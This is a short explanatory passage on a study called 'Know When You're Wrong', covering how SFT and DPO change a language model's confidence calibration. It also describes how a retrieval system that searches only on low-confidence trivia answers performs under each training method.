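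Unreliable confidence scores matter most when software acts on them. *Know When You're Wrong* also tests a system that searches for documents only when the model is unsure of a trivia answer. With the SFT model, searching for 58% of the questions gave 95% of the benefit of always searching. With the original model, raising the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions searched only from 25% to 31%, because nearly every score was close to 0 or 1. The study didn't test the DPO model this way, but its scores on the same questions were just as polarised. A developer who relies on such a threshold should set it again after DPO. If the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, a short round of SFT on the model's own correct answers may help, since that is largely how the study trained its SFT model on the maths and trivia questions.
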